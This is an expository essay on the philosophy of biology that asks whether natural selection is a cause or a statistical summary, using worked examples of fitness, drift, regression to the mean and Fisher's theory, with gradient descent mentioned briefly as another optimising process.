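# Causal and statistical explanation of natural selection, and of other optimising processes

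## Selection, fitness and drift: the ideas behind the dispute

Natural selection is the central explanatory idea of evolutionary biology. Organisms differ, some of the differences help them survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents, so the helpful traits become more common over the generations. Biologists use this process to explain how species arise and why organisms suit their environments. Philosophers of biology disagree about what kind of explanation this is. They dispute whether selection causes a trait to spread through a population or whether "selection" is the name for the spread itself.

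The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells an example from Charles Darwin. Wolves with long legs run faster than other wolves, catch more prey and starve less often, and their pups inherit the long legs. Everyone in the dispute accepts that each hunt and each death by starvation has ordinary causes. They disagree about whether selection caused long legs to become common. Causalists say it did, because they hold that selection is literally a cause of change in populations. Statisticalists hold that the models of population genetics, the mathematical theory of how populations change, explain by using the statistical properties of a group rather than the causes at work in it. For them, "selection" summarises the hunts, births and deaths that caused the change.

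### A worked example

A population is a group of individuals whose make-up can change through births, deaths, arrivals and departures. A trait is heritable if, on average, offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble other members of the population. For now, fitness means the number of offspring an individual leaves. Selection is a change in a population, or a tendency to change, that goes with differences in fitness. The phrase "goes with" is deliberately weak because the dispute is about whether selection is a cause.

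Suppose that a population has 100 members, 50 of type A and 50 of type B. They reproduce once, without mating, and then die. Each A leaves 3 offspring and each B leaves 2, and all the offspring are of their parent's type. The next generation has 150 A's and 100 B's, so A has risen from 50% to 60%. The general rule, which the textbook page *Derivation of Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* sets out, is that a type's new frequency equals its old frequency times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population:

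0.5 × 3 / 2.5 = 0.6

Over the next three generations, A's share rises to about 69%, 77% and 84%. The increases get smaller because fewer B's remain for A's to replace, although each A still leaves 3 offspring and each B still leaves 2.

Anyone who knows the starting share and the two offspring numbers can calculate these percentages without knowing what A and B are. A might be long legs or resistance to a disease. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about what the 3 and the 2 stand for, and about whether anything in the calculation refers to a cause.

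Real populations seldom follow such a calculation exactly. Suppose now that the habitat has room for only 100 adults, so that most of the young die before they can breed, and that these deaths strike A and B without distinction. One would expect 60 A's among the survivors. By accident there are 57. Drift is this departure of actual change from expected change, here three percentage points, or, in another usage, the chance process behind it. The usual model treats the adults as independent draws from a very large pool of young, of which a share *p* is A. The probability that exactly *i* of *N* adults are A's is then

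*N*! / (*i*! (*N* − *i*)!) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*)

With *p* at 0.6 and *N* at 100, the expected result of 60 has a probability of only about 8%, and 57 has a probability of about 7%, so the shortfall is unremarkable. The same shortfall of three percentage points among 10,000 adults would be extremely unlikely, because the typical departure shrinks from about five percentage points to half a point. Drift also accumulates. Even if two types have equal fitness, chance will eventually take one of them to 100%, and the other can then return only through new mutations or migration.

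The 57% case shows a fault in the provisional definition of fitness. If fitness is the number of offspring that actually survive, then the 50 A's had 57 survivors, or 1.14 each, and the 50 B's had 43, or 0.86 each. With these figures the rule gives exactly 57%, so there is no departure from its prediction to call drift. The definition also invites an old complaint, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, that if the fittest are by definition those that leave most offspring, "the survival of the fittest" is a truism and explains nothing. Philosophers commonly answer by treating fitness as a propensity, a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring. A fit organism may then die childless through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break.

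In some cases, even the expected number of offspring is too simple a measure of fitness. The philosopher Robert Brandon compared an organism that has 2 offspring every year with one that alternates between 1 and 3. Both average 2, but after four generations at these rates the steady line has grown sixteenfold and the alternating line only ninefold. Such refinements rest on a distinction between vernacular fitness, which is an individual organism's capacity to survive and reproduce in its environment, and trait fitness, which is the expected growth rate of a whole type. The simple example does not need this distinction yet, because its 3 and 2 can serve as expected numbers of offspring, and the actual numbers may differ from them by chance.

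Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, argue against the kind of accounting that would split the 57% result into ten points added by selection and three taken away by drift. They consider two organisms that differ only in eyesight. If the one with poor sight walks off a cliff, the death looks like selection; if lightning kills the one with good sight, it looks like drift. Some philosophers define the terms along these lines, with selection as a sampling of organisms that discriminates between their traits and drift as a sampling that does not. Matthen and Ariew reply that a probabilistic theory abstracts from single events, and that sorting the deaths one by one misunderstands it. Looking back on the paper, they later called it incoherent to credit selection with 80% of the history of the human eye and drift with the other 20%. Part of the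 dispute, then, is whether "plus ten, minus three" describes two causes or a forecast and its error.

An optimising process tends to move a system towards higher values of some measure. In the example, selection is such a process and the measure is average fitness, which rises from 2.5 at the start to 2.6 once A has reached 60%.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training machine-learning systems, is another optimising process. A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a formula measures the error of its outputs on a set of examples. The training program calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats this many times. There is usually one model throughout, with no offspring or rivals, so it is an open question whether anything in the procedure counts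 as selection.

### The narrow and the broad use of "selection"

Biologists use "selection" in a narrow and a broad sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "focused" and "capacious". In the narrow sense, selection is one factor in a single generation's change, and biologists account for inheritance, mutation and drift separately. In the worked example, it is whatever the difference between 3 and 2 contributes to the step from 50% to 60%. In the broad sense, selection is Darwin's whole cycle of variation, inheritance and differential reproduction, which can repeat until it has built an eye out of a light-sensitive patch. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave a well-known statement of the broad sense in 1970: individuals vary, the variants differ in their rates of survival and reproduction, and fitness is heritable.

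A small change to the example shows how the two uses differ. Suppose each A still leaves 3 offspring and each B leaves 2, but every parent's young are half A and half B. A parents still outreproduce B parents, so selection in the narrow sense is as strong as before. But the next generation has 125 A's and 125 B's, because both types of parent produce the same mix of young. Lewontin's conditions are not met, and selection in the broad sense does not occur.

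Each use has its own controversies. For the broad use, one is whether a population has to change to count as undergoing selection. Darwin would have thought not, since he explained the persistence of two forms of flower in some plant species as an adaptation that promotes crossing between plants. Another is how far the idea extends beyond organisms, for instance to immune cells or the spread of cultural habits.

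The dispute about causation concerns the narrow use of "selection", which refers to a single factor within Darwin's whole cycle. Everyone agrees that the whole cycle, with its births, deaths and inheritance, is full of causes. The single factor can be expressed mathematically in more than one way. Some modellers identify selection with the fitness values, which stay at 3 and 2 throughout the example. Others identify it with the covariance between trait and offspring number in the Price equation, an identity that splits up the change in a population's average trait. This covariance shrinks as the B's disappear.

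Drift can also leave one type with more offspring than another, so a definition of selection in the narrow sense must require more than differential reproduction. In 1987 the historian of science Jonathan Hodge compared how textbooks do this, and Pence's *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection* starts from his comparison. Some textbooks use statistical terms, requiring the difference in reproduction to be "systematic" or "nonrandom". Others require it to result from differences in fitness or adaptation. Hodge contrasted both with an outright causal requirement that the varying trait itself affect how many offspring its bearers leave.

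The choice of definition matters when a trait spreads only because it accompanies a useful one. Suppose that the A's have a harmless marking that always accompanies keen eyesight, and that the B's lack both. The marking spreads from 50% to 60%, and its spread is not random in the statistical sense. On the causal requirement there has been no selection on the marking, since it helped nobody to reproduce, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith draws that conclusion about such cases. Including causation in the definition of selection therefore settles the disputed question in advance, while defining selection by statistical pattern alone favours the other side.

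### How the dispute arose

Darwin's wording supports both readings. Darwin Online's side-by-side comparison of the editions of *On the Origin of Species* shows that in 1859 he used the name natural selection for the "preservation of favourable variations" and the rejection of injurious ones. That sounds like an outcome of the struggle for existence, which for him included success in leaving progeny as well as staying alive. Yet he also called natural selection ["a power incessantly ready for action"]. When readers objected that he had made selection into a deity, he added a passage in 1861 saying that such language was metaphorical and that by Nature he meant only the "aggregate action and product of many natural laws".

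Most historians read the *Origin* as an attempt to prove that selection is a true cause of evolution. Bradley (2022), in *Natural selection according to Darwin*, argues instead that Darwin saw selection as a consequence of variation, inheritance and the struggle for existence. He cites an 1860 letter in which Darwin complained that his ally Thomas Huxley gave too much importance to such a proof. The 1861 passage fits Bradley's reading well, though Darwin could deny that selection is a deity and still believe it is a cause. In any case, Darwin had no mathematical theory of populations, and the later dispute is largely about how to interpret such a theory.

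Much of that theory came from the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. Darwin had argued in words that selection needs variation in fitness, and Fisher set out to express this mathematically (Hancock 2024, *Fisher, Fitness, and the Fundamentals of Population Genetics*). Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness, or how widely fitness is spread around its average for genetic reasons. The worked example follows a version for separate generations, in which the variance is divided by the average fitness. Half the population lies 0.5 above the average of 2.5 and half lies 0.5 below, so the variance is 0.25. Dividing this by 2.5 gives 0.1, exactly the rise from 2.5 to 2.6.

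Variance is a property of a group, and Fisher's theorem does not refer to legs, prey or anything else in the life of an organism. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, reports that Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, and adds that its exact meaning had long been a mystery. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) contrasts Fisher's abstract law with the detailed model of change in actual populations developed by his great opponent, Sewall Wright, and concludes that the two theories are incommensurable.

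Philosophers at first interpreted the mathematics causally. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) is the classic statement of what Pence calls the received view: selection is a causal process that drives evolutionary change, comparable to a force in Newton's mechanics, and fitness describes its strength and direction. In 2002, Matthen and Ariew's paper and *The Trials of Life*, by Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew, attacked this view. Both treated selection as a statistical trend in a population and attributed causation only to what happens to individual organisms.

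Replies followed quickly, and the argument continues. Pence, who has published on the causalist side, thinks it has stagnated because the participants talk past one another. He counts at least five groups of questions that are treated as one debate. One is how to define selection and drift, which a person can answer without deciding what fitness is a property of or what kind of explanation a mathematical model can give.

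## How causal and statistical explanations differ

Well before philosophers of science asked what kind of explanation a mathematical model of selection can give, they had asked this about other mathematical models. In the 1960s, they were trying to work out how a probability can explain anything.

Carl Hempel gave the standard account of explanation in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He treated an explanation as an argument whose premises are laws and particular facts, and whose conclusion is the event to be explained. If the law is statistical, the conclusion does not follow with certainty, so Hempel required the premises to make it highly probable. He called this inductive-statistical explanation. In his example, John Jones recovered from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Nearly everyone with the infection who takes penicillin recovers, so Jones's recovery was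 very likely.

High probability turned out to be neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. Nearly everyone with a cold who takes vitamin C recovers within a few weeks, but so does nearly everyone who doesn't take it, so the vitamin does not explain the recovery. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, strikes only a minority of untreated patients, but nobody gets it without syphilis, so a patient's syphilis helps explain the paresis.

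### Screening off and intervention

Wesley Salmon proposed that an explanation should cite the factors that change an outcome's probability, even if the outcome remains improbable. A factor *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *E* within a group *A* if P(*E* given *A* and *C*) differs from P(*E* given *A*). By this test, syphilis is relevant to paresis, one of its late complications, but vitamin C is not relevant to recovery from a cold. To explain an outcome, one divides the group by relevant factors until no further division changes the outcome's probability.

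Some relevant factors still do not explain. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but it does not explain the storm. Suppose that over 1,000 days the air pressure falls sharply on 200, and that a slightly faulty barometer registers most of these falls and a few that did not happen:

| | Needle falls | Needle steady |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls | 135 storms in 180 days (75%) | 15 storms in 20 days (75%) |
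| Pressure steady | 4 storms in 80 days (5%) | 36 storms in 720 days (5%) |
| All days | 139 storms in 260 days (53%) | 51 storms in 740 days (7%) |

The needle looks highly relevant over all the days, but it makes no difference once the pressure is known. On days of falling pressure, the chance of a storm is 75% whatever the needle does. In Salmon's terms, the pressure "screens off" the needle from the storm.

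Screening off removes the barometer from the explanation, but it does not identify the causes. If the falling needle lowered the air pressure, and the low pressure then brought the storm, the pressure would still screen off the needle, and the table could be the same. Salmon came to treat statistical relevance as evidence about causes. By 1984 he held that explaining an event means tracing the continuous processes and interactions that led to it. Some philosophers still try to define causation by patterns of probability. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that such theories cannot satisfactorily explain why scientists' methods for inferring causes from correlations succeed.

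On Salmon's later account, explaining why the pressure of a mole of gas drops when it expands at constant temperature would mean tracing the paths of about 6 × 10²³ molecules. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), objected that nobody could do this, and that even a complete record would omit the important fact that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same final pressure.

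On Woodward's own account, interventionism, we explain an outcome by identifying what would have changed it. *X* is a cause of *Y* if an intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability. An intervention is a change to *X* from outside, made so that any effect on *Y* runs through *X*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for interventions. P(*Y* given *X*) is the probability of *Y* among the cases in which *X* happens to occur, and P(*Y* given do(*X*)) is the probability of *Y* when an intervention brings *X* about.

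In the table, P(storm given needle falls) is 53%. Now suppose that somebody draws days by lottery and pushes the needle down on those days. The weather takes no notice, so the pressure falls on 20% of them as usual:

P(storm given do(needle falls)) = 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19

Storms follow on 19% of the chosen days, which is their ordinary rate. Under the absurd hypothesis that the needle causes storms, pushing it down would have raised the rate to 53%. An intervention can therefore distinguish two hypotheses that both fit the table. Interventionism also applies to the gas, without requiring anyone to track individual molecules. Halving the volume at constant temperature doubles the pressure, so the volume causally explains the pressure.

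An intervention is itself a causal notion, so this account does not reduce causation to something simpler. In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, David Papineau calls the interventionist programme insufficiently deep, though not mistaken, partly because it leaves the techniques of causal inference unexplained. Woodward himself conceded that a derivation may explain an outcome non-causally by showing how it depends on something nobody could intervene on. For example, the stability of planetary orbits depends on the number of dimensions of space.

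However, in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, he rejects every form of statistical explanation in the tradition of Hempel and Salmon. He counts Hempel, Salmon and Michael Strevens among the very large majority who believe in it. Work in that tradition is mostly about how a probability could explain a single outcome, such as Jones's recovery, whereas the dispute about selection is about whether statistics alone can explain a pattern in a group.

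### Regression to the mean

The usual example of such a pattern comes from Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, who noticed that very tall parents have children who are tall but, on average, less exceptionally so. School tests behave in the same way. Suppose that a large year group sits two tests, that the scores on each follow a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is 0.5. Express each score as a number of standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, above or below the mean. If the two sets of scores have the standard joint bell-shaped distribution, then

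average second score = 0.5 × first score

Pupils who scored 2 points above the mean on the first test average 1 point above it on the second, and those who scored 2 points below it average 1 point below.

Many different sets of causes could produce this result. For example, each score might be the sum of a lasting ability and the day's luck, which vary equally. Among pupils who scored 2, ability and luck would then contribute 1 each on average, and only the ability would carry over to the second test. The same result can occur without luck. The first test could cover algebra and geometry and the second geometry and statistics, with skills in the three subjects varying equally and independently and every score measuring skill perfectly. Half of what each test measures is common to both, so the correlation is again 0.5 and the top scorers again fall from 2 to 1. *Ignoring regression to the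 mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity* also makes the general point that imperfect correlation is enough to cause regression to the mean, even without measurement error.

The pattern also holds backwards in time. Pupils who scored 2 above the mean on the second test averaged only 1 above it on the first, and nothing that happened on the second day can have caused their lower scores on the first. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives a similar warning about heights. A better diet is probably not the best explanation for parents being shorter than their adult children if adult children also tend to be shorter than their parents.

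The size of the effect in inches depends on the spread of each measurement as well as on the correlation. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches and a correlation of 0.5. Each extra inch of parental height predicts 0.5 × 2.8 / 2 = 0.7 of an inch in the child. A parent of 70.2 inches, one standard deviation above the mean, has children who average 69.6 inches, half a standard deviation above. If the children's standard deviation had been 4 inches, each extra parental inch would have predicted a full inch, and the children would on average have been as far from the mean in inches as their parents.

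Although extreme scorers tend to move towards the middle on the second test, the overall spread of scores stays the same, because pupils with the same first score scatter around their expected second score. Some of the many pupils who first scored near the middle get extreme scores the second time, replacing those who moved inwards. In the example, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the expected scores is 0.5², or 0.25, and the variance of the scatter is 0.75. Together they make 1, the same as on the first test.

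Not everyone accepts that regression explains anything. *Scientific Misunderstanding* quotes a remark that to say scores changed "because of regression" is to say that they changed because they changed. The phrase alone is indeed empty, but the calculation gives the size of the fall and shows that with a correlation of 0.8 the top scorers would have averaged 1.6. The paper adds that a male student may be expected to gain weight or to lose it, depending on whether he is compared with men or with everybody. That is a good reason not to explain one student's weight by regression, but it is a much weaker objection to explaining a group's average, where the group is part of the question.

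The Dunning–Kruger effect, a disputed case from psychology, shows how much the choice between causal and statistical explanation can matter. The effect is the finding that people who do badly on a test tend to overrate their performance, and it is often taken to mean that the incompetent cannot see their own incompetence. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* fits the data almost perfectly with a simple model that takes account of the limits of the scale, since someone at the very bottom can only overestimate their position. The paper concludes that the effect does not reflect human nature. The close fit shows that the data do not require a special psychology of incompetence, though it cannot show that no such psychology exists. The paper also argues that the mechanism behind regression needs explaining in each application, which is at odds with the view that a purely statistical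 explanation is enough.

### Explanations that leave out the actual causes

Galton built a device to show how a regular pattern can come from irregular events. Lead shot falls through rows of pins and collects in compartments at the bottom. Each pellet bounces left or right at each pin, and its path is unpredictable, but the heap is always roughly bell-shaped. With ten rows and an even chance at each pin, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely paths. Of these, 252 have five bounces each way and end in the middle, while only one leads to each end. About a quarter of the shot therefore lands in the middle compartment and about a thousandth at each end.

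Holmes and Ariew report in *Statistical Autonomous Explanations and the Patterns of Nature* that Galton did not think the board solved his problem. It showed how a bell curve forms, but he wanted to know how heredity keeps the curve the same from one generation to the next. His eventual answer, in 1889, was the mathematics of regression. The historian and philosopher Ian Hacking called this explanation "autonomous" because it relied on a statistical law that Galton had not first reduced to underlying causes.

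In *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, Ariew, Rice and Rohwer (2015) developed Hacking's remark into an account of autonomous statistical explanation. They contrast Galton with the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who read a bell curve as evidence of constant causes that set the average and accidental causes that scatter individuals around it. Quetelet used statistics to find these causes and then treated them as the explanation, whereas Galton, on their reading, treated the curve itself as the explanation.

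Ariew and his colleagues define an autonomous statistical explanation as one that accounts for a large-scale regularity in a system with many varied parts. One assumes that the population fits an idealised statistical distribution and then deduces the regularity from the mathematics of that distribution. They accept that deduction alone is not enough, as Hempel's critics had shown. The derivation must also show how the regularity would have differed if the population's statistical properties had been different, a requirement they take from Woodward without his demand that the dependence be causal. It may also show which details of individual lives make no difference to the regularity. They believe that population genetics explains the spread of fitter types in this way.

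A normal curve in one generation does not by itself entail a normal curve with the same mean and variance in later ones, contrary to what they write in discussing Galton. In a model where each child has one parent, and the child's expected deviation from the mean is half the parent's, as in the tests, the population keeps its variance of 1 if the scatter around that expectation has a variance of 0.75. If the scatter has a variance of 1, the next generation's variance is 1.25, and the variance rises over the generations towards 1.33. The explanation therefore needs a premise about how much children of similar parents differ. That premise is statistical in form, but it is true because of the biology of inheritance.

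Holmes and Ariew raise a different objection to the 2015 account. They read it as relying on the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. They object that the theorem requires all the quantities to have the same distribution, which the flour and salt in a loaf of bread do not. Only the simplest version of the theorem requires this; others allow the distributions to differ so long as no single quantity dominates. Holmes and Ariew instead use the principle of maximum entropy, by which the normal curve builds in the least further information of all the distributions with a given mean and variance. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who pioneered this approach, offered it as a rule for inference from incomplete knowledge, and it is not obvious that a good rule for guessing the shape of a heap of shot also explains why the heap has that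 shape.

Fisher's account of the sex ratio is a different sort of case, because it describes a process that corrects itself. Suppose that a population has 40 males and 60 females, who together produce 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average 3 offspring and the females 2. Parents who produced sons will have more grandchildren than parents who produced daughters. If the tendency to produce sons is heritable, it spreads, and males become more common until their advantage disappears at equal numbers. An excess of males sets off the same process in reverse. (The argument assumes that sons and daughters cost their parents the same.)

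Sober used Fisher's sex-ratio argument in *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983). He wrote that a causal explanation shows how an outcome was in fact produced, whereas Fisher's argument shows that the population would have reached equal numbers of males and females by any of a wide range of routes. Fisher's explanation therefore omits the actual starting ratio and births. Ariew and his colleagues cite Sober in support, but they do not claim that every equilibrium explanation is statistical, and Fisher's argument does rely on the reproductive advantage of the rarer sex.

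Marc Lange's *Really Statistical Explanations and Genetic Drift* (2013) defines statistical explanation more narrowly. According to the summary in *Natural Selection and the Nature of Statistical Explanations* (Deulofeu Batllori, 2023), a "really statistical" explanation uses only the fact that a process is chancy and shows the result to be "just a statistical fact of life". Lange's examples include pupils who do badly on one exam and better on the next, and a radioactive source whose emissions look steady over long periods and erratic over short ones. If a source emits 10,000 particles an hour on average, the hourly count typically varies by about 100, or 1%. Over a period short enough that the expected count is only 100, it typically varies by about 10, or 10%. Physics explains why the atoms have a constant chance of decay, but Lange replies that causes behind an explanation's premises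 do not make the explanation causal, because it does not have to explain its own premises.

### Whether these explanations are causal after all

Bradford Skow disagrees with this line of thought in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* (2014), where he defends a version of David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. Such information can be very general. A detective who learns that the poisoner was one of the dinner guests has learned something about the cause of death, though not who did it. Similarly, someone who learns that a population would have reached equal numbers of males and females from almost any starting point has learned something about how it got there. On this view, Sober's contrast is between detailed and general information about causes, and both kinds explain causally.

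One possible reply is that Skow's title limits the thesis to particular events, while Galton and Fisher were explaining general patterns. This reply is weaker than it seems, because it is a particular fact that this year's top scorers averaged 1 on the second test, and each of their scores had causes. Lange has accepted that one could in principle explain such a fact by combining all the individual histories, although he thinks the statistical explanation gives a kind of understanding that the histories do not. Witteveen (2019), in *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy*, thinks this concedes too much and argues that no amount of causal history can deepen an explanation by regression. Stefan Roski holds the opposite view, that each of Lange's examples is either a causal explanation or not an explanation. Lange (2022), in *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations*, answers that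 only collective facts have explanations of this kind, and that Roski misses the insight they give.

Strevens also defends the causal view by asking why chancy processes produce stable frequencies. Suppose a wheel is divided into many narrow red and black sections of equal size. As the speed of the spin increases slightly, the result changes from red to black and back again, so about half the speeds within any small range lead to red. Red comes up about half the time because of the way the wheel turns speeds into colours, and it hardly matters who spins the wheel or how hard, provided that the speeds do not cluster within extremely narrow bands. Strevens developed this idea in *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), and in *Depth* (2008) he treated such explanations as causal ones that omit every detail that makes no difference. On this view, a frequency that stays the same whatever the particular causes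 still has a causal explanation, because those causes share a structure that makes their differences cancel out.

Galton's board supports him. If the board is tilted so that each pellet has a 60% chance of bouncing right, the peak of the heap moves one compartment to the right. This intervention changes the shape that the mathematics was supposed to explain. Peter Lipton's example of sticks thrown into the air raises the same question. A photograph will show more of them near the horizontal than near the vertical, because about 71% of the directions in space lie within 45 degrees of the horizontal. *"Because" without "Cause"* recasts a case with sticks, and others like it, as arguments of Hempel's inductive-statistical form with plausible assumptions added. The main assumption is that the sticks point in all directions equally often. If a thrower releases them all upright and without spin,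 that assumption is false and the geometry doesn't explain how the sticks are oriented.

A defender of statistical explanation can grant all of this and still argue that the step from premises to conclusion is purely mathematical. In the example of the two tests, a teacher could repeat the first test, on algebra and geometry, instead of setting the second. If the pupils' skills had not changed, the correlation would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the regression would vanish. So people can change the correlation by intervening on its causes. But given a correlation of 0.5, the fall from 2 to 1 follows mathematically, and no intervention can change that. The remaining question is whether causal information, which explains the premise, also explains the conclusion once the premise is given.

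Lange and Ariew's group must show that statistical premises can completely answer some questions about populations, and that learning the causes would not improve anyone's understanding of those answers. Random and independent sampling is a particular difficulty for them because it is one of the conditions for an autonomous explanation, and whether real births or pellets satisfy it depends on how they influence one another. Mohan Matthen's *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* addresses the problem differently. Salmon wanted every relevant factor included, but Matthen allows a theory to leave out factors that affect the probabilities when they are extraneous to its project. This allows explanations without the full causes, but someone then has to justify each omission.

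Nobody denies that causes lie behind every statistic, so Skow and Strevens have to show that an explanation citing a statistic works by conveying something about those causes. They also need a notion of causal information that excludes something, because if any truth connected with an event's history counts, their thesis is true by definition. *Explanatory Schemas and the Process of Model Building* argues that Strevens and Lange both put too much weight on whether an explanation is causal or statistical. That may be fair for many uses of models, but the dispute about selection depends on this question. The offspring numbers 3 and 2 could be like the correlation between two tests, a summary from which the result follows whatever produced the correlation, or like the tilt of Galton's board, which someone can change to move the heap.

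Ariew and his colleagues distinguish the claim that selection is not a cause of evolution from the claim that population genetics explains without citing causes. They defend only the second, so a proof that selection is a cause would not refute their position.

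## The statisticalist case: selection as a summary of births and deaths

Statisticalists think critics have often missed this distinction, partly because the view's defenders had scattered it over many papers. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) put the pieces together in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*. They limit statisticalism to one kind of evolutionary model by separating two meanings of "fitness".

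### Two kinds of fitness and two kinds of model

Matthen and Ariew pointed out in 2002 that vernacular fitness, the fitness of individual organisms, allows comparisons but not calculations. A naturalist may see that one wolf has better prospects than another without knowing how much better, and so cannot calculate how fast long legs will spread. That calculation requires the trait fitness of long-leggedness, which population geneticists usually estimate by counting offspring.

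Matthen and Ariew compare trait fitness to the expected return on an investment. Profits and dividends make an investment grow. A return of 6% a year is that growth, estimated and projected into the future, rather than a further cause of it. On this view, the 3 and the 2 in the worked example are forecasts of how fast the A's and the B's multiply, and do not cause the A's to multiply faster.

Vernacular fitness and trait fitness explain different changes. Suppose a population consists of two brown animals and two grey ones, which reproduce asexually. One animal of each colour is strong and leaves four young of its own colour, while the other is weak and leaves none. Half of the family lines die out, and the vernacular fitness of the four animals explains which half. But the population is still half brown. A model of colour frequencies would show no change and would give brown and grey the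 same trait fitness, since each colour averages two young per parent. Predicting which lines will last requires knowing each animal's prospects, but not its colour. The growth rates of the colours are enough to predict their frequencies, without knowing which animal is whose parent.

Walsh and colleagues therefore sort evolutionary models into two kinds. Darwinian models describe how individuals survive and reproduce according to their own capacities, and everyone agrees that these models are causal. Modern Synthesis models, which take their name from the union of Darwin's theory with genetics in the early twentieth century, describe how the frequencies of traits change when trait fitnesses differ. Statisticalism is a thesis about Modern Synthesis models alone. It holds that they refer to statistical properties of types and explain why the frequencies of types change, but do not cite the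 causes of the change.

As early as 1961, the philosopher Marjorie Grene distinguished a purely statistical "genetical selection" from Darwin's causal kind. According to Walsh and colleagues, she accepted that selection in the statistical sense is not a cause, but not that the statistics explain anything. Contemporary statisticalists need both claims, so their case depends heavily on whether explanations like Galton's can be autonomous.

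On the statisticalist view, every birth and death still has causes, and one can explain an evolutionary change by listing them. Walsh and colleagues give the example of the peppered moth around Birmingham, where a dark form became common. Predators took fewer dark moths than pale ones, which is enough to explain the change without any figure for trait fitness. Walsh and colleagues argue that this explanation leaves out whatever the moths have in common with the grey squirrels of North America, among which a dark form has also spread. They add that it does not show what would have happened if the births and deaths in Birmingham had gone slightly differently. The point about squirrels is good, but the second point understates the causal explanation, which does imply that the dark moths would have lost their advantage if predators had taken both forms equally.

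### The argument against forces

In 2002 the statisticalists argued mainly against Sober's comparison of evolutionary theory with Newton's mechanics. A body stays at rest or in steady motion unless a force acts on it, and Sober holds that a population likewise keeps its gene frequencies unless an evolutionary force acts on it. He counts selection, mutation, migration and drift as such forces, and treats the total change as their combined effect.

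Matthen and Ariew reply that forces have to be separable. If gravity and an electric force act on a charged oil drop, a physicist can calculate the acceleration each would produce alone and add the two. They argue that nobody can do this for selection and drift.

Drift has no predictable direction, which makes it an odd sort of force. It also adds nothing to the explanation of an unlikely result. If someone tosses a fair coin four times, the chance of two heads is 6 in 16 and the chance of four heads is 1 in 16. The same coin and the same way of tossing it explain either result, so we don't need an extra influence to explain four heads. Matthen and Ariew apply this to two similar populations in which a trait is equally advantageous. The trait takes over in one and dies out in the other, yet exactly the same set of probabilities may explain both outcomes. The same reasoning applies to the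 57 A's in the worked example.

Matthen and Ariew later rejected the idea that selection was responsible for 80% of the evolution of the human eye and drift for 20%. They relied on a distinction between facts about groups and facts about individuals. We can say how much good eyesight raises the chance of a long life in a large group, but it makes no sense to ask how many of one old animal's years came from good eyesight and how many from luck. They hold that the same is true of the history of a trait. Human beings probably lost their body hair in a small population, and chance has more scope in histories of that type, but there is no answer to how much chance contributed to the one history that took place.

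Selection is also hard to separate from inheritance. Suppose that every organism has two copies of a gene with versions *a* and *b*, and that nearly all those with two copies of the same version die at conception, while those with one of each thrive. If the organisms reproduced asexually, the *ab* type would take over almost at once. If they reproduce sexually, two *ab* parents conceive on average one *aa* and one *bb* for every two *ab*, so half of the conceptions in every generation are *aa* or *bb*, however severe the selection. It is hard to describe this as a balance between a force of selection and a force of inheritance, because selection cannot act on its own here. Without some system of inheritance, nothing would pass from one generation to the next. In *The Trials of Life*, Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002) give a closely related argument that such an equilibrium is unlike that of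 a feather floating in the air, or of an oil drop hanging motionless between gravity and an electric force.

The argument is strong against the idea of separate forces that add up, but it does not show that selection is not a cause. Light and water are both causes of a plant's height, even though nobody can say what share of it came from each. Someone who gives up the comparison with Newtonian forces can still hold that selection is one of several causes that work only in combination.

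### Four commitments

Walsh and colleagues base their wider conclusion on four commitments: selection is a higher-order effect, trait fitness is a primitive concept, the models are neutral about what a population consists of, and selection and drift exist only relative to a model. Sober told them that many causalists accept some of these, and they answered that only statisticalism is consistent with all four.

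A higher-order effect is a change in a whole that results from causes acting on its parts individually. The standard illustration is an analogy that Matthen and Ariew introduced in 2009. Suppose that two particles of equal mass move apart inside a box, each at one metre per second, so that their centre of mass, the midpoint between them, stays still. The left-hand particle hits the wall and rebounds at the same speed. Both particles are now moving to the right at one metre per second, and from that instant so is the midpoint. The midpoint's motion changes immediately because the positions of the particles fix its position geometrically. No signal passes from the particle to the midpoint, and there is no time for one to do so. The midpoint also exerts no force on anything.

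In the same way, once all the births, deaths, arrivals and departures have happened, the new share of A's follows by arithmetic, and nothing else has to act on the population to change it. Statisticalists hold that selection is this change in shares, and that it summarises the lives of organisms as the movement of the midpoint summarises the movements of the particles.

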